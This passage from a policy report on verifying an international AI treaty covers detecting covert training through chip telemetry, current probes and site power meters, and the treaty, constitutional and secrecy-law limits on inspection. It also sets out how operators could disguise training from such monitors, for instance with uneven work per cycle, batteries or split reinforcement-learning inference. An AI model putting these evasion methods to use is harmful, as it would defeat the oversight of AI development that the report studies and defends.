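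The device also does nothing about a model that stays on site or that someone carries out on a drive. It would have to work alongside guards at the doors and compute accounting, which could reveal missing chip-hours.

### Monitors inside the chips

In principle, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model, or count its own operations. Baker and colleagues think such records could eventually be the most accurate, but they doubt that the present generation of chips is secure enough. Intel reported that people had found 55 flaws in its own and AMD's comparable security features in 2024. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

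Ansari compares ways to count the operations a chip performs. The H100 chip already has counters that developers use to find faults, but the operator can access them through the chip's control software. Another proposal would spread up to 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of its area. Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research, partly because no working prototype exists.

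### Telling training from inference

Inspectors might not need to examine every record if they could recognise training by monitoring a chip from the outside. During inference a model only makes predictions, while each training cycle also involves calculating corrections and updating the model's parameters. The update is the easiest step to recognise because the chip is mostly moving data to and from memory, and its power use briefly drops.

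Data centre chips already report their own power use, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took one reading a second from nine types of Nvidia chip during 1,404 runs, and used the readings to build a program that told training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and improving the program. Its accuracy against the hardest disguises was between 43 and 87 per cent when it had not been trained on them. It also raised false alarms on about 3 per cent of work that was not training, which would mean about 1,500 false alarms from a single check of 50,000 chips.

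These readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the method suits a cloud company monitoring its customers better than inspectors monitoring a state. A current probe clipped around a chip's power cables bypasses that software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used one to make 930 five-second recordings of an Nvidia H200 running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

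They also tested four ways to disguise training, checking whether the program could detect each one after practising on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth mixed small updates to a few added parameters with ordinary inference, and the program detected it in only 48 to 88 per cent of recordings, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which helps inspectors because even an undetected run takes longer.

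A program trained on known disguises may miss new ones. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that is built only from recordings of the declared work and raises an alarm when the current looks different. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that frequency, probes on 50,000 chips would produce about 5,700 an hour. Inspectors would probably have to limit their response to cases where many chips raised the alarm together.

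The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the original recording being free of undeclared training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor missed one of the hidden runs and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor by running training of their own. They would also need a sample of every kind of work the site is allowed to do. The experiment used a model of only 168 million parameters, and a real site might run dozens of much larger ones.

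### Training rhythms in a site's power supply

One power meter for a whole site may be enough to detect a big training run, which would spare inspectors the large job of fitting a probe to every chip. Thousands of chips go through the training cycle together, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator did nothing to hide the training, the program detected at least 96 per cent of runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of periods without training. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

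Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective. The strongest version hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the program still caught 87 per cent of runs. In a small experiment, this method required 93 per cent more computing to train an equally good model. With that increase, a run of seven or eight weeks would take about 15 weeks.

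All the power data in this study came from a simulation in which one job used 90 per cent of the site's peak computing power. A run on 20,000 of 50,000 chips would stand out less. Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm in the power draw, and an operator might install them simply to protect the power grid. Inspectors could respond by placing a second meter between the batteries and the chips. Some ordinary inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, may have a similar rhythm and cause false alarms.

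### Why the difference is blurring

Reinforcement learning makes all these tests less useful, because much of it is inference. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, so if the developer trains on only one in ten of the model's attempts at a task, 77 per cent of the operations are inference. This inference can also run on separate chips, which do exactly what they would do for a customer. A program could correctly label those chips "inference" and inspectors would still miss most of the computing used in the reinforcement learning.

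Frequent large transfers of parameters to a supposed customer service would also be suspicious, because the chips that generate attempts during training need fresh copies of the model as it improves. An operator could shrink these transfers by sending only the changes. Re-running samples in a sealed room would help more, because software there could scan the content and detect that the "customers" were setting the same mathematics problem a thousand times. But a company might also do that to test a finished model, so the agreement would have to specify which uses count towards the threshold before inspectors could apply it.

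Permitted training causes a similar problem. If a site is allowed to adjust small models for its customers, detecting training there does not show that anyone broke a rule, and inspectors still have to find out how large the run was. Counting the chips used for each job is little help against a state, because it can split one large job into many innocent-looking ones, as Scher and Thiergart point out.

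One suggested way to prevent training at sites that only serve customers is to install network equipment that lets data flow only forwards. A large model works in layers, and an operator can put the early layers on one group of chips and the later ones on another. Inference sends results forward through the layers, but training must also send corrections back, which the equipment would block. The equipment would probably need a custom design, and it is unclear how easily an operator could get round it.

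### What has to be in place before the suspicion

Most of these methods work only if someone installed the equipment, or started keeping the records, before the suspected training took place.

| Method | State in December 2026 | Needed before the suspicion | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's logs and bills | In use | Nothing new | False entries |
| Readings from the chips | Tested on nine types of chip | Protection against tampering, which is not yet ready | False readings, some disguises |
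| Current probes | Tested on single chips | A probe on each chip and, for Kimpson's method, supervised recordings | New disguises, corrupted recordings |
| Site power meter | Simulated | A meter that takes at least two readings a second | Uneven training cycles, batteries |
| Hashes of traffic | Designed | Taps on every outside link | Messages hidden in answers, drives that people carry out |
| Re-running samples | Parts tested, no complete system | Hashed records and a sealed room | Forged or duplicated records |
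| Metering inside chips | Needs research | New or modified chips | Flaws in the hardware |

A team arriving at a declared site with none of this in place could still ask for the operator's records. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing logs as usable now. The team could compare these records with the power company's figures and staff accounts. It could also install a meter that day, but the meter would record only later activity, and an operator who had been cheating would probably have stopped by then.

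As an easy first step, operators could send the inspectorate a daily hash of the logs they already keep. This requires only software, so it could begin as soon as an agreement took effect, long before anyone had fitted taps or probes. An operator could still write false entries, but it would have to invent them that day, without knowing which ones inspectors would later ask about, and it could not rewrite them after an accusation without detection.

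## Legal limits on an international investigation

International inspectors have no police powers. They can attach a meter to a data centre's power supply or demand its logs only if the state where it is located has given them the right. That right normally comes from a treaty, which binds only the states that have ratified it.

### Consent and withdrawal

A state can agree to part of an inspection system and decline the rest. According to the IAEA, 47 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force in mid-2025.

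A state may also join a treaty long before it lets inspectors in. A non-nuclear state that joins the NPT has to bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months of starting to negotiate it. North Korea took more than six years, and at the end of 2024 three other members had still not brought theirs into force. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests in its notes that an AI treaty could likewise leave the details of inspection to later talks with each state. That would make the treaty quicker to conclude, but a reluctant party could prolong the talks while its chips kept running.

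Leaving a treaty is easier still. Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give its reasons to the other parties and the Security Council, but neither can refuse the withdrawal under the treaty. If an AI agreement had the same terms, a state with 100,000 H100s could give notice and spend the three months preparing its data and code. It could then finish a 10^26 FLOP training run 29 days after its withdrawal took effect, without breaking any rule.

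MIRI's draft agreement would require a withdrawing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and would let the other parties act against it afterwards if it raced towards superintelligence. The 12 months would give them more time to respond. But a government that withdraws because it thinks its survival is at stake is unlikely to spend that year disabling its own chips, and the clause might deter some governments from joining.

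Inspections can also stop while a treaty is still in force. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how this happened under New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on weapon numbers, but neither could check the other as before, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could likewise lose its inspectors over a dispute unrelated to cheating, such as a crisis over Taiwan.

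### The Security Council and the veto

Only a binding decision of the UN Security Council can legally require a state to accept inspection without its consent. UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. If the Council finds a threat to peace, it can order a state to accept inspectors, as it did with Iraq in Resolution 687, and back the order with sanctions or force.

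The Council can also make rules for every country. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every state to register its large clusters of AI chips, including those that had not joined an AI agreement.

Such decisions need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. A permanent member may veto a decision about itself. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates that the United States has 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity. The Council could therefore order inspections in a middle-sized country with no ally among the permanent members, but the United States and China, the two countries best able to train a forbidden model, could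 block inspections on their own territory.

Diplomats have once found a way to stop a veto from blocking UN sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, suspended earlier sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and Russia and China could not block it, although both rejected it as invalid.

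An AI agreement could include something similar, with inspections starting automatically unless the Council voted to stop them. The permanent members accepted this mechanism for Iran but might not accept it for themselves. The mechanism also did not secure access for inspectors. The *U.S. Statement* on the IAEA Board's resolution that November said that Iran was still refusing access to all its nuclear facilities and had not reported on its uranium stocks for more than five months.

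### Inspecting the leading powers first

This problem does not arise under the NPT, because Article III requires safeguards only for each "non-nuclear-weapon State". Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty does not provide for inspections to check that they do.

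The five recognized nuclear-weapon states can withdraw material from the safeguards they accept voluntarily, and the US Additional Protocol lets the government exclude anything of direct national security significance. The IAEA can still do its main job despite these exemptions, because that job is to stop other states from building weapons.

An AI agreement could not follow the nuclear precedent of exempting countries that already had the technology by a certain date. That would leave out the United States and China, whose laboratories are the main reason for having an agreement, and inspecting everyone else would achieve little. The first inspections would have to take place in those two countries, which have the most secrets to protect and are best able to refuse.

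The NPT also offers each group something in return. The non-nuclear states get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons. The United States and China already have the chips, so neither needs an inspectorate's permission to get them. Either could gain little beyond confidence that the other is holding back.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes reciprocal inspections, in which American and Chinese inspectors would examine the whole of each other's frontier laboratories. If one side refused entry, the other could do the same without a United Nations vote. This is probably the most realistic legal basis for inspecting the two leading countries, but it would give other countries no say, and either side could end it immediately.

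### Warrants for private buildings in the United States

The American government could not simply send foreign inspectors into a company's data centre, even if it wanted to, because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and a treaty cannot override it.

The main precedent for business inspections is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In September 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant and turned the inspector away because there wasn't one. The Court ruled for Barlow, five to three, more than two and a half years after the visit.

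The ruling is a limited obstacle because officials can get a warrant for a routine inspection by showing that they chose the site by reasonable, neutral standards. They do not have to show that anyone has probably broken the law. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, which keeps the visit a surprise. Random checks of declared data centres could meet these standards if Congress wrote the selection method into law.

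An AI law that made cloud companies hand over their logs on demand could be unconstitutional in the United States. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, on pain of up to six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck this rule down by five votes to four because hotel owners had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. Google, which runs some of the world's largest data centres, filed a brief on the hotels' side. The Court suggested that officers who suspect tampering may guard the records until a judge has heard the objection. If an operator can delete logs in minutes, guarding them would have to include making a copy or a hash that the operator could not change.

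An exception lets officials inspect businesses in "closely regulated" industries without a warrant. By 2015 the Court had recognised only four such industries: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. Congress could try to add frontier AI by licensing it, arguing that it is dangerous in a way that hotels are not. But courts also look for a history of supervision, which AI lacks. They also look for inspections regular enough to limit officials' discretion, and a challenge inspection prompted by one suspicion is not regular.

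More simply, the government could get consent in advance by requiring companies to accept inspections as a condition of a licence to operate a large cluster. This would not cover a company hiding a data centre, because it would not apply for a licence.

### How American law treats chemical weapons inspectors

Congress has already set rules for international inspections in the United States, through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The rules are in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, and several would cause trouble if Congress copied them for AI.

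| Rule for chemical inspections | Effect of the same rule on AI inspections |
|---|---|
| An owner may refuse entry "for any reason or no reason", and officials then need an administrative warrant for a routine visit | Manageable, if the agreement sets neutral rules for choosing sites |
| A challenge inspection without the owner's consent needs a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause | The accuser's evidence would have to satisfy an American judge |
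| Research, financial and personnel data are off limits unless the convention requires them | The agreement would have to name training logs, code and staff records expressly |
| No sample may go to a laboratory abroad | Inspectors might have to analyse drives and logs inside the United States |
| An FBI agent accompanies almost every team | Employees might be afraid to talk |
| The President may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security | The government could protect a secret project of its own |

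Probable cause is a moderate standard. In the imagined case of the aluminium works, the missing chips and the unexplained electricity use might be enough for a judge, but a tip from a foreign intelligence service might not be if the service would not say how it got the information. The warrant application must also show a probable violation of American law, so Congress would first have to make undeclared training illegal.

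A less obvious weakness is that the American government applies for the warrant. This works well when a private company is under suspicion. But if the government had hired a contractor to train a model in secret and came under suspicion itself, officials would have to ask a judge for permission to expose their own project.

The President's power to refuse a challenge inspection is hard to reconcile with the convention, which gives states no right to refuse one. No President has yet had occasion to use the power, but it weakens the American position in other disputes. In September 2025, American diplomats objected in the *U.S. Statement* (2025) that Iran had passed a law placing "undue conditions" on its cooperation with the IAEA. Under the general law of treaties, neither the United States nor Iran can use its own legislation as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

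The ban on sending samples abroad may hinder AI inspections less than chemical ones. Testing chemical samples at an outside laboratory is an important safeguard against tampering by the host. With computer records, inspectors could take away only hashes and do the rest of the checking in a sealed room on the site. The agreement would need to state that a hash does not count as a sample.

Negotiators could ask Congress for a law with no presidential veto next time, but the history is discouraging. The Senate approved the convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than the required two-thirds, and attached 28 conditions, including the ban on sending samples abroad. Without such protections, a future AI treaty might not get the votes it needs. A compromise would be to keep the veto but treat its use as a breach of the agreement, so that other parties could respond at once.

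### State secrets in China

Chinese law could prevent companies and their staff from giving inspectors information. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in 2024, covers science, technology and economic development as well as defence, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as secret. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the government's approval. It is unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as such a body, but few Chinese engineers would risk handing over data. Under the counter-espionage law, which China broadened in 2023, passing on documents or data related to national security can amount to spying.

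These laws would rarely stop a Chinese government that wanted inspections, because it can approve the disclosure itself. A US court might block an inspection that the President had promised, but in China the greater risk is that officials use secrecy law as a convenient reason to refuse one.

A dispute over financial audits offers some evidence of what persuades the Chinese government to allow foreign inspections. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities cited sovereignty and state secrets to keep American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining audit papers they had never been able to see. The case shows that an agreement between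 governments can give inspectors access despite China's secrecy laws, although audit papers are much less sensitive than a military AI project and China had a great deal of money at stake.

An AI agreement could require China to publish both a standing approval covering named types of record and a promise not to prosecute staff who spoke to inspectors. In return, Beijing would probably ask the United States to restrict the President's power to refuse. Staff might also doubt the promise, since the Chinese government could withdraw it.

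### Trade secrets in Europe

In the European Union the main concern is protecting trade secrets. A 2016 directive covers information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A training method or a model's parameters would usually qualify. The directive allows laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities, so the EU or its member states could pass a law giving an AI inspectorate access to them.

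Leaks of secrets are a harder problem, because international officials usually have immunity from lawsuits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW is not liable when its staff breach confidentiality, although its Director-General can waive the immunity of the person responsible. A European company might be unable to sue anyone if its best algorithm reached a competitor.

The fear that inspections will expose proprietary information can prevent an agreement. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly for this reason. As a partial solution, the American chemical weapons law of 1998 lets companies claim compensation from the government for damage that inspectors cause. European governments could offer the same. However, a leaked algorithm might be worth billions of euros, and a company would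 struggle to prove that an inspector had leaked it when a departing employee could have done so just as easily.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests a treaty under which an international network of national AI safety institutes oversees audits and can pause development if the risks are unacceptable. A company might find its own country's officials less threatening than foreign inspectors, and those officials would already have powers under domestic law. This would suit the supervision of private companies, but it would be nearly useless against a government's own covert project, because the national institute would work for the government it was investigating.

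### Military and intelligence sites

Governments own their military data centres, so they can admit inspectors without a warrant, but these are the sites they are least willing to open. Treaties differ on whether governments must allow inspections of military sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no exemption for military bases. Nuclear safeguards have a limited exemption, which lets a state without nuclear weapons withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as fuelling a submarine's reactor. This exemption has become more awkward now that Australia and Brazil both plan to have nuclear-powered submarines.

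Even a small exemption would create a serious loophole in an AI agreement. If a state with 2 million H100-equivalents could exempt 5 per cent of them from inspection for military work, it could use those 100,000 chips for the 29-day run described above. The parties could instead cap the exemption at a fixed number of chips, such as a thousand H100s, but armed forces that rely on AI for intelligence and planning would probably want many more.

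*Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that a treaty might have to cover even the most sensitive uses of AI. It estimates that states could verify rules for computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, but expects AI-enabled weapons to remain very difficult to check. It recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors could examine the chips without walking through a command centre. However, governments would have to build separate halls and move existing equipment, and a rival would learn from the new hall where the military's computing was.

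### The right to watch from outside

Outsiders need no permission to photograph a data centre from orbit. No state owns the outer space above its territory, and satellites have passed freely over other countries since 1957. Aircraft, including drones, need the state's permission to fly over because a state controls its own airspace.

States can still make satellites less useful by hiding what is on the ground. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 therefore barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's national technical means of verification or impeding them through deliberate concealment. The START I treaty went further and banned most encryption of the data that missiles transmit during test flights, so that each side could interpret the other's data.

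These clauses would need substantial rewriting for AI. A tarpaulin over a missile silo has no obvious civilian purpose, but a data centre may have a roof over its cooling equipment to reduce noise. The 1972 treaty avoided a similar dispute by exempting existing construction practices. An AI agreement could do the opposite and require large data centres to leave their cooling equipment visible, though owners would have to alter some buildings. It could not ban encryption, because banks, hospitals and all other data centre users depend on it.

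The 1972 clause also protected only methods consistent with international law. It would cover a satellite, but probably not an agent who bribed a technician or a hacker who broke into the cooling controls. A state could prosecute either of them without breaking the agreement.

An inspectorate that bought commercial satellite images would depend on the laws of the seller's country too. From 1996, US law barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those on sale elsewhere, and for years the limit was a resolution of two metres. At that resolution, analysts would have had trouble recognising the equipment on a data centre's roof. Member states could promise not to restrict sales to the inspectorate, or the inspectorate could buy from several countries.

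### Data centres in other countries

A violator might place or rent chips in a country where inspectors have fewer rights. Several governments could then claim jurisdiction over the same building, because a state has authority over what happens within its borders under the territorial principle and over its citizens and companies abroad under the nationality principle.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the two conflict. The authors compiled public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects, worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States, and recorded who operated each one. The data run to the third quarter of 2024.

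| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in projects reported as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |

The American share of investment is much higher than the American share of projects because American companies run the most expensive sites. The researchers could attribute investment only to American companies in 26 countries, and only to Chinese companies in eight. The figures are rough because investment is only a stand-in for computing capacity and the researchers found no operator for 53 per cent of the projects. Public information about China is especially poor, so the Chinese share is probably too low.

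Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to provide data wherever they store it, which is useful to an inspectorate. If a country refused to join an agreement but relied on an American cloud company, the US government could order the company to hand over its billing records or to cut off a customer.

An American order to a company that runs a data centre abroad would not get inspectors into the building, because the host state would still control access. The host might also forbid the company to comply. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland, and the company fought it for more than four years, until Congress changed the law in 2018. Many governments want data centres on their own soil to escape foreign control, and would resent an inspectorate that worked through Washington. A state might respond by switching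 to local or Chinese operators, which could make its chips harder to monitor.

An AI agreement could divide responsibility among states with wording similar to that of the NPT, whose safeguards cover peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere". If a Chinese company rented chips from an American operator in Malaysia, for example, Malaysia could be answerable for access to the building, the United States for the operator's records, and China for what the company trained. The three governments could blame one another, so the agreement would have to name the one that inspectors should approach first. The host state is the obvious choice because only it can admit them.

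### States outside the agreement

A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not joined it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that its draft agreement could still work without every country, provided the members controlled the supply of advanced chips. Members would get access to shared computing for beneficial uses, and poorer members would also get technical help. States that stayed out would lose access to new chips and face bans on selling their AI services to members. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere, so that researchers could not escape the rules by moving abroad.

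Denying chips is the strongest part of this plan, since each state may decide what its companies export. It can also lead countries to consent to inspection. The NPT forbids its members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless the resulting material is under safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement" built on today's export controls. Buyers would have to accept inspection before receiving chips. This would work best against countries that cannot make their own chips. It would affect China much less, and would not affect chips already delivered.

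MIRI expects those older chips to wear out, but that could take a long time. At the failure rate of about 0.45 per cent a year found at the American supercomputing centre, a state with 100,000 chips would still have more than 95,000 after ten years. Failures may become more common as chips age, and old chips would fall behind new ones, though better algorithms would partly offset both.

MIRI's draft allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or destroy a dangerous project in a state that never joined. The legal basis for this is much weaker. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. The members of an AI agreement could ask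 the Council to authorise force, but any permanent member could veto the request. They could also consent in the agreement to such action against themselves, but that consent would not extend to a state that had never signed.

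## Deciding whether a violation has occurred and what follows

An inspectorate will usually have only indirect evidence, such as chips unaccounted for, a picture of unexplained cooling equipment and an informant's story, each of which could have an innocent explanation. It will rarely find a forbidden model stored with its training logs. Its staff must judge what the evidence shows as a whole, and governments must decide how to respond.

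### Combining several methods

If several methods work independently, and their chances of detecting a violation are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

Suppose a hidden data centre has a 50 per cent chance of showing up in the chip accounts, a 40 per cent chance of being visible from outside and a 30 per cent chance of being reported by an insider. The chance that all three methods miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 per cent, so the chance of detection is 79 per cent. Baker and colleagues hope to combine six "largely independent" layers in this way: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

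However, one act of concealment can weaken several methods at once. A violator might, for example, put the project on a closed military base that already has guarded halls and generators, where staff risk prison if they talk and the armed forces order the chips through a secret budget. If each method's chance of detecting the project falls to 10 per cent, the combined chance is only 27 per cent.

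A violator can also choose where to train. An inspectorate might detect 90 per cent of secret training at declared sites and 79 per cent at hidden civilian ones, but a careful government would use a military site, where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a system by its weakest part. In this example, a modest improvement in access to military sites would help a lot, while a seventh method of detecting civilian violations would add almost nothing.

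Repeating one method helps less than the formula suggests. A power meter has 288 five-minute periods a day in which to detect training. If these were independent chances, it would almost never miss a full day of training. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, it still missed up to 13 per cent of the best-disguised runs, partly because the researchers set a stricter limit on false alarms for the full day, and partly because an operator who hides training well in one period will probably hide it in the next.

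### Fifty innocent sites

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate sites, one of which is a violator. A test flags a real violator 90 per cent of the time and an innocent site 5 per cent of the time. It will wrongly flag about 50 of the 999 innocent sites. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged site is the violator is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018

or less than 2 per cent, even though the test sounds accurate. If all the sites were in one country, inspectors limited to 20 challenge inspections a year, as in MIRI's draft agreement, would need two and a half years to visit every flagged site. There would still be a one in ten chance that the violator was not among them.

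Inspectors can do much better by combining tests before they visit. The table assumes three tests, each as accurate as the one above, whose errors are independent.

| Rule for flagging a site | Chance of flagging the violator | Innocent sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test used alone | 90% | 50 |
| Any one of three tests | 99.9% | 142 |
| At least two of three | 97% | 7 |
| All three | 73% | 0.1 on average |

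Requiring two alarms out of three is better than a single test on both counts, and seven or eight visits would fit within the yearly limit. But the tests have to differ in kind, because a refrigerated warehouse could set off both a heat test and an electricity test, though it would not appear in the records of missing chips.

False alarms also affect trust. The single test would flag about 50 sites in a country with no violator. A rival could call all of them suspicious, and the host could complain that inspectors had intruded on its companies for no reason. The parties could reduce this problem by measuring the error rates beforehand and publishing how many alarms they expect from an honest country. Only a number well above that would then count against a country.

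### How much proof is enough

The right standard of proof depends on what will follow. Let *F* be the harm from acting against an innocent state and *M* the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. Acting does less harm on average than waiting if the probability of guilt is above

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

A letter asking for an explanation does hardly any harm to an innocent state, so a 1 per cent probability of a violation might justify sending one. If wrongly imposing sanctions would be as bad as letting a violator go, the probability needed to justify sanctions is 50 per cent. If bombing an innocent country would be 19 times as bad as letting a violator go, the probability needed to justify bombing is 95 per cent.

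This reasoning becomes dangerous when one side believes that *M* is nearly infinite. A government convinced that a rival's model could kill everyone might conclude that a 1 per cent chance of a violation justified an air strike. An agreement would be safer if it set a separate standard of proof for each response before anyone was under suspicion.

Existing verification bodies do not require certainty. The IAEA called the destroyed Syrian building "very likely" a reactor, and the OPCW's investigators attribute a chemical attack to a party when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that it was responsible. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets no standard for an ordinary finding of violation. Its standard for using force is "credible evidence" that a state or group is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. That standard seems too low, since an informant's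 account can be credible but wrong.

### Three verdicts, and what to do about a refusal

Inspectors could find a violation, find none, or reach no conclusion. If they find none, they should report how likely they were to notice one, because finding nothing in a week with full access is much stronger evidence of compliance than finding nothing in an afternoon in two rooms. If they reach no conclusion, they should explain why, since mixed evidence calls for more investigation, while missing evidence may be the host's fault.

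When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly demanding steps. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts from both sides. They could then check the suspicious site more intensively, for instance by sampling more of its chips or interviewing more of its staff. The IAEA does something similar when it makes a plant remeasure its whole stock. Because this is slow and expensive, it gives operators a reason to keep good records. Next, inspectors could ask for more detail from the automatic tests than a pass or fail, and finally read the operator's code themselves.

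In an emergency, they could demand that the chips be switched off while they investigate. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each H100, closing a site with 50,000 of them for a month would cost about $72 million. That is a large loss for a company that may be innocent, but the parties could agree to compensate it. A pause would not stop training at a site that inspectors had not found. The last step is a partial penalty, meant to deter a state from committing many small, doubtful violations that add up to a large one.

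A refusal of access is evidence of a violation, but its strength depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance of a violation, that violators refuse entry 80 per cent of the time, and that innocent states do so 20 per cent of the time to protect other secrets. A refusal then raises the estimate to 31 per cent. If the agreement penalised refusal, and innocent states refused only 2 per cent of the time while violators refused as often as before, a refusal would raise the estimate to 82 per cent.

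An agreement could define a state's refusal to admit inspectors as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that it could also presume that the state is hiding a violation. Treating refusal only as a breach is safer, because the parties could stop chip deliveries on the day of a refusal and resume them when the inspectors got in, without anyone having to claim that a forbidden model existed.

A finding should also name the violator. If a company has trained a model on rented chips, the cloud provider or the host government may have been involved or unaware. Baker and colleagues would require both to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice, and would treat a failure to report as a sign of complicity. Such a failure could also result from incompetence, so it would work better as a reason to investigate than as proof.

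### Who should judge

Technical staff understand the evidence best, and governments find it harder to dismiss their findings as political. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, after a Russian veto had ended an earlier investigation. In January 2023, almost five years after the Douma attack, the staff blamed the Syrian air force for it. Russia and Syria rejected the finding.

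Staff also depend on the governments they judge. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China, sitting as the Executive Council, would fund the technical body and appoint its head, whom they could recall. Each could veto the body's decisions. Staff may also have their own biases, such as reluctance to admit that an expensive investigation found nothing. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides should test monitoring methods under assumptions agreed beforehand, with disclosed funding and independent replication. The panel could keep sensitive methods secret but publish its conclusions and their margins of error.

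A political council can weigh consequences that engineers cannot, but its members vote according to their alliances. The draft appears to require consensus for a finding of violation, as it does for all the Council's "proactive" decisions, and it does not stop an accused member from voting. MIRI describes the Council as a possible neutral arbitrator, but in a dispute between its two founding members, only the accuser and the accused would vote. Excluding both from the vote would be better, though this would require a larger council.

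The parties can also judge for themselves whether a violation has occurred, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which looked like a breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, but admitted the violation in 1989. In 1981 the American government had also accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxic "yellow rain" for use in South-East Asia, but scientists later found that samples were mostly bee droppings. A government can be right or badly wrong about a rival, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

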